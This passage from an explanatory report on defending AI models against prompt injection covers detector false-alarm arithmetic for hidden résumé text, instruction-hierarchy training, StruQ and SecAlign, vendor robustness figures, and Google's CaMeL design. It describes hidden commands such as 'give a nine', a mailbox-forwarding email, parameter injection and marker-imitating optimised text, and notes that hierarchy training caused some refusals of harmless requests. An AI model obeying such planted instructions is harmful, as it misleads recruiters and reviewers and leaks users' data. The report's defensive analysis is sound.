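- Of the 2,000 injected files, it flags 1,900 and misses 100.
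- Of the 198,000 clean files, it flags 1,980.

The employer receives 3,880 alarms, and 51% of them concern honest applicants. In general, if *p* is the share of files that are injected, *m* the share of those that the detector misses and *a* the share of clean files that it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The result depends strongly on what counts as an injection. The 1% is close to the share of hireEZ résumés with any hidden text, but only about 0.07% contained a hidden instruction. If the employer wants to find only those, the same error rates would produce about 133 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones, so about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

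When attacks are rare, a lower false-alarm rate helps more than a lower miss rate. In the first example, halving the misses would catch 50 more injected files, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare 990 honest applicants from being wrongly flagged. With PhantomLint's false-alarm rate of 0.09%, the detector would flag only about 180 clean files, and 91% of its alarms would be correct. Manual checks by Zhang and colleagues imply that their main detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of clean résumés, which is why most of its alarms are correct even though hidden text is rare.

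An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would still turn away some honest people. The hireEZ detectors show the flagged passage, so a recruiter can check whether it is a hidden command or leftover template text before deciding what to do.

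## Training models and limiting their powers as defences

Besides using warnings and filters, developers can train a model to weigh instructions by their source, or limit what the model can do once an attacker has fooled it. Training can help with any task, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Limits can completely prevent attacks that need an action the surrounding software can block.

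### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and those in web pages, files and other tool output last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a shop's developer has told a chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, the chatbot should agree to answer a customer in Spanish but refuse to help with an essay.

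In one of the two kinds of training examples, the instructions are compatible. The researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For instance, the developer's message might ask for product descriptions and the user's for 50 words in Spanish. Without such examples, a model could learn to ignore users altogether.

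In the other kind, a lower-ranked text contains an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The model learns to answer as if it had never received the lower-ranked instruction. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or a tool's output as conflicting. By that rule, if a résumé contains "Print yes", the model should ignore it and answer the hiring manager's question honestly. The rule makes examples easy to produce, but it is too strict for a user who wants an agent to follow the steps in a manual.

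Wallace and colleagues applied the training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its robustness rose by up to 63%. The model also became more resistant to kinds of attack not in the training examples, but it refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini, which Jia and colleagues tested with the combined attack. On Yupei Liu's benchmark, the ASV was 0.68, while the model scored 0.71 on the same tasks with no attack. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.73. GPT-4o mini therefore did the attacker's tasks about as well as it did them for its own user.

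Jia and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is ineffective against varied injected prompts. The scores support that conclusion for GPT-4o mini, but they don't show that the hierarchy training had no effect, because there was no version of the model without it to compare. The hierarchy also depends on where the application puts outside text. If the software puts a résumé in the user's message instead of a slot for outside content, the applicant's text gets the same rank as the user's.

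### StruQ and SecAlign

Sizhe Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed StruQ, short for "structured queries", to give the instruction and the data separate parameters, as Willison had wanted in 2022. The software reserves markers for the boundaries between instruction, data and reply, and deletes any copies of them from the data so that an attacker can't forge a boundary.

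The markers would do little unless the model had learned what they mean, so StruQ also trains the model on a mixture of clean examples and contaminated ones, which have an extra instruction in the data. In both kinds, the model learns to answer only the instruction in the proper slot.

SecAlign, by an overlapping team, also trains the model on the reply it should avoid. Each contaminated prompt *p* comes with a desirable reply *y*⁺, which answers the user, and an undesirable reply *y*⁻, which answers the attacker. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce the loss

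−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*p*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*p*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*p*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*p*))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts the difference in brackets into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The loss falls as the desirable reply gains probability relative to the undesirable one. StruQ's training raises the probability of the desirable reply without directly penalising the undesirable one.

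According to Jia and colleagues, the original papers reported ASVs near zero for hand-written attacks. For optimised text, they reported 0.04 with StruQ and zero with SecAlign. But those tests mainly used one injected instruction, which was to print a short fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues repeated them with many different tasks on three versions of Llama 3 8B. In each cell below, the first number is for Yupei Liu's benchmark and the second is for the multiple-choice questions.

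| Version of the model | Score with no attack | ASV, combined attack | ASV, optimised text | ASV, optimised text adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both methods almost completely stopped the combined attack. This matters for documents because the combined attack can be written by hand, which is how ordinary applicants and authors write their injections. Some of the remaining successes may be accidental, since the StruQ model got only 35% of the multiple-choice questions right with no attack, and a model that picks a wrong option will sometimes pick the one the attacker wanted.

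Optimised text was much more successful, particularly against StruQ, but the attacker needs the model's parameters. These results come from only 50 cases on the benchmark and 25 on the multiple-choice questions. For the adapted version, Jia and colleagues imitated the reserved markers with ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly. The software deletes exact copies of a marker but lets these imitations through.

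Jia and colleagues also adapted the combined attack. The adapted version did no better against SecAlign, but against StruQ it raised the ASV from 0.03 to 0.09 on the benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.16 on the multiple-choice questions. They nevertheless write that it did no better, perhaps because it was about twice as long.

The defences also made the model worse at legitimate tasks. SecAlign lowered the benchmark score by 0.17 and StruQ by 0.11. The original papers found no such loss, but they measured quality by asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Two models that both beat a weak opponent most of the time can get similar scores even if one is much better than the other. When Jia and colleagues used the undefended Llama as the opponent, the judge preferred StruQ's reply in 21.6% of cases and SecAlign's in 36.4%.

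*Meta-SecAlign* adapts the method to larger models. It gives outside text a separate slot and uses the model's own replies as training targets, so that training changes its answers to ordinary requests less. In INFUSE, this training cut the success of attacks on agents by more than half, but some attacks still succeeded.

### Results from system cards

A system card is a report in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new ones in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its models on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable 5.2 card has a section on prompt injection in agents. Results for earlier models can't replace tests of the new ones, but they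 show how much a robustness figure depends on the test and the number of attempts.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Cross considers the gap between the two figures the important result, because agents process so much outside content. The gap may partly reflect a harder set of indirect attacks. The direct figure isn't a jailbreak rate, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection separately.

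A figure of 97.13% would be less reassuring if it were the chance of stopping a single attempt, because an attacker with 20 independent attempts would then have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713²⁰).

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show that real attempts can be far from independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would pass 98% by the 20th, but it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. Some attacks probably kept failing however often the testers repeated them. Repeated attempts still made success more than four times as likely, and safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

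Anthropic also uses an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, which counts how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The Decoder gives these results for four Claude models:

| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% |

In June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5's result the best yet on this test, and Opus 5 later improved on it. The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to mean much, since Anthropic applies its agent safety findings for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 too.

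Digital Applied (2026) reports a separate coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement within one test, but its practical meaning depends on whether the rates count individual attempts or scenarios in which any of the 200 succeeded.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

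These tests cover agents working in browsers, code and on-screen interfaces, so a good result doesn't show how much a hidden sentence would change a model's assessment of a résumé or manuscript.

### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

David C of the NCSC advised developers to limit the damage a successful injection can do. Ma and colleagues call such defences "system-level". They don't have to recognise an injection, but they need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

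An ordinary agent works in a loop, using the result of each action to decide on the next, so anything it reads can change its plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a design called CaMeL that instead fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and can call for tools, but never reads untrusted content. The reading model processes that content but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

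Suppose a user asks, "Send Ana the file she asked for in her last email." Ana's email politely requests the agenda for Thursday's meeting. In a simplified account, CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools. It writes a short program to find Ana's last email, get the name of the file she wants, find that file, and send it to her address in the user's contacts.
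2. The interpreter fetches the email, without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model extracts the name of the file and returns only that.
4. The interpreter labels the name as coming from Ana's email. It fetches the agenda, whose label lists the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The address came from the user's contacts and Ana may read the agenda, so the email goes out.

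Suppose somebody has added an instruction to Ana's email to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The reading model might follow it, but it can't send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding a mailbox. The interpreter runs only the program that the planning model wrote beforehand.

A fixed plan isn't enough, because the attacker could make the reading model return the name of a different file. Ma and colleagues call this "parameter injection", where the agent uses the right tool but the attacker chooses one of its inputs. If the file is a salary spreadsheet that Ana isn't allowed to read, the label stops the email or makes the system ask the user for permission. If Ana is allowed to read the file, the check passes and she gets the wrong document.

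The protection therefore depends on the policy somebody sets for who may receive each kind of data. A user who sees too many requests for permission may start approving them without reading them. The system must also check the labels everywhere data can leave it. EchoLeak sent data to the attacker when Copilot's answer appeared on the screen, so checking only outgoing emails wouldn't have stopped it.

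### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which simulates work with email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The 67% figure quoted in some articles comes from the paper's first version.

CaMeL has particular trouble when the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the whole plan before reading the list. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three groups that help to show where the difficulty lies:

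- The user specifies the action and all the details, as in a request to pay a named person a stated sum.
- The user specifies the action but leaves details to a document, as in a request to pay the attached bill.
- The user leaves the action itself to a document, as with the to-do list.

CaMeL can fix the plan in advance for the first two, but it needs its labels to protect the details in the second. For the third, the developer has to give up either the task or some of the protection. Ma and colleagues argue that people typically leave at least some details to the agent. The drop in completed tasks could therefore be larger in everyday use than the seven points measured in AgentDojo.

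Ma and colleagues cite a study called ASPI, which found that pushing an agent to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request sharply increased its susceptibility to injection.

Other designs leave the agent's loop in place and limit the tools it may call. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about what the user's task requires. Five of the ten defences in *AutoDojo* almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. After Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks, only Progent remained effective among those five. This result supports limiting an agent's actions, but it covers only one model.

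Ma and colleagues also found that most of the ten defences either left the agent insecure or made it considerably less useful. The two restrictive designs in INFUSE made no measurable difference, perhaps because a restriction meant for a short list of office tools is hard to apply to a command line, where one permitted command can do many things.

### When the harmful result is also the permitted one

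In a résumé screener built like CaMeL, the planning model writes a program that opens the résumé, gets a score out of ten from the reading model, and saves the score for the recruiter. If the résumé contains a hidden instruction to give a high score, the reading model could return a nine instead of a five.

The interpreter would not intervene here, because the program received a number, as expected, and the number went to the intended recipient. The attacker hasn't added a step or sent any data to a stranger.

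Labels don't solve this problem. The interpreter can record that the score depends on text from the applicant, but every legitimate score depends on that text too, and a rule against using such scores would make the screener useless. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a similar example, in which an attacker makes an assistant summarise an email falsely. Their guarantees cover the actions a system takes and the movement of data, and a false summary can leave both unchanged.

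The same applies to a favourable review of a weak paper or a slanted summary of a court filing. Copilot for Word has a similar problem, because users want it to write figures into their reports. Restricting the assistant's access to email or the internet would prevent other attacks on these users, but it wouldn't make the figures or the summary more accurate.

Asking the reading model a narrower question can reduce the attacker's influence. The screener could ask for the dates of each job and the passage that supports them, rather than an overall score. Ordinary code could then add up the years of experience, and a recruiter could check the passage on the visible page. A hidden command to "give a nine" would not work because the model would not be giving a score. Invented jobs would still get through, so recruiters would still have to check whether applicants are telling the truth, as they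 did before prompt injection.

Peer review is harder to break up in this way. Software can check whether a paper reports its sample size, but reviewers must also judge whether the work is sound and important. If a model makes that judgement, it has to resist instructions hidden in the paper, so training and human review remain necessary even when its permissions are very strict.

### Users' prompts and documents compared

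Users have some authority to instruct a model, and a model that resisted every request would be useless, so a defence against users has to limit their authority without removing it. A document has no authority of its own. The same defence can therefore work quite differently against users and against instructions hidden in documents.

| Defence | Against a user's typed prompt | Against instructions in a document |
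|---|---|---|
| Warnings and delimiters | Restate the developer's limits, but the user can reword the request and try again | Weaken simple attacks on short texts, but did almost nothing on long documents in *LongPIBench* |
| Filters | Can block familiar attacks, but may also block honest questions | Can block familiar attacks, but often miss injections that look like ordinary content |
| Comparing the page with the text layer | Doesn't apply, because a typed prompt has no separate page | Can expose hidden text, but not visible instructions |
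| Instruction hierarchy | Ranks the developer's rules above the user's requests and leaves the user free within them | Ranks the document below both, if the application marks it as outside content |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Offer little protection if the user's text goes in the instruction slot | Greatly weaken hand-written attacks, but optimised text can still succeed |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Can confine users to their own data and transactions, even if they fool the model | Limit the damage, but the attacker can still misuse whatever access the assistant keeps |
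| A fixed plan with labelled data, as in CaMeL | Treats the user's request as trusted, so the developer needs separate rules to limit it | Stops the document from adding steps and controls where data goes, but can't prevent a biased score or summary |
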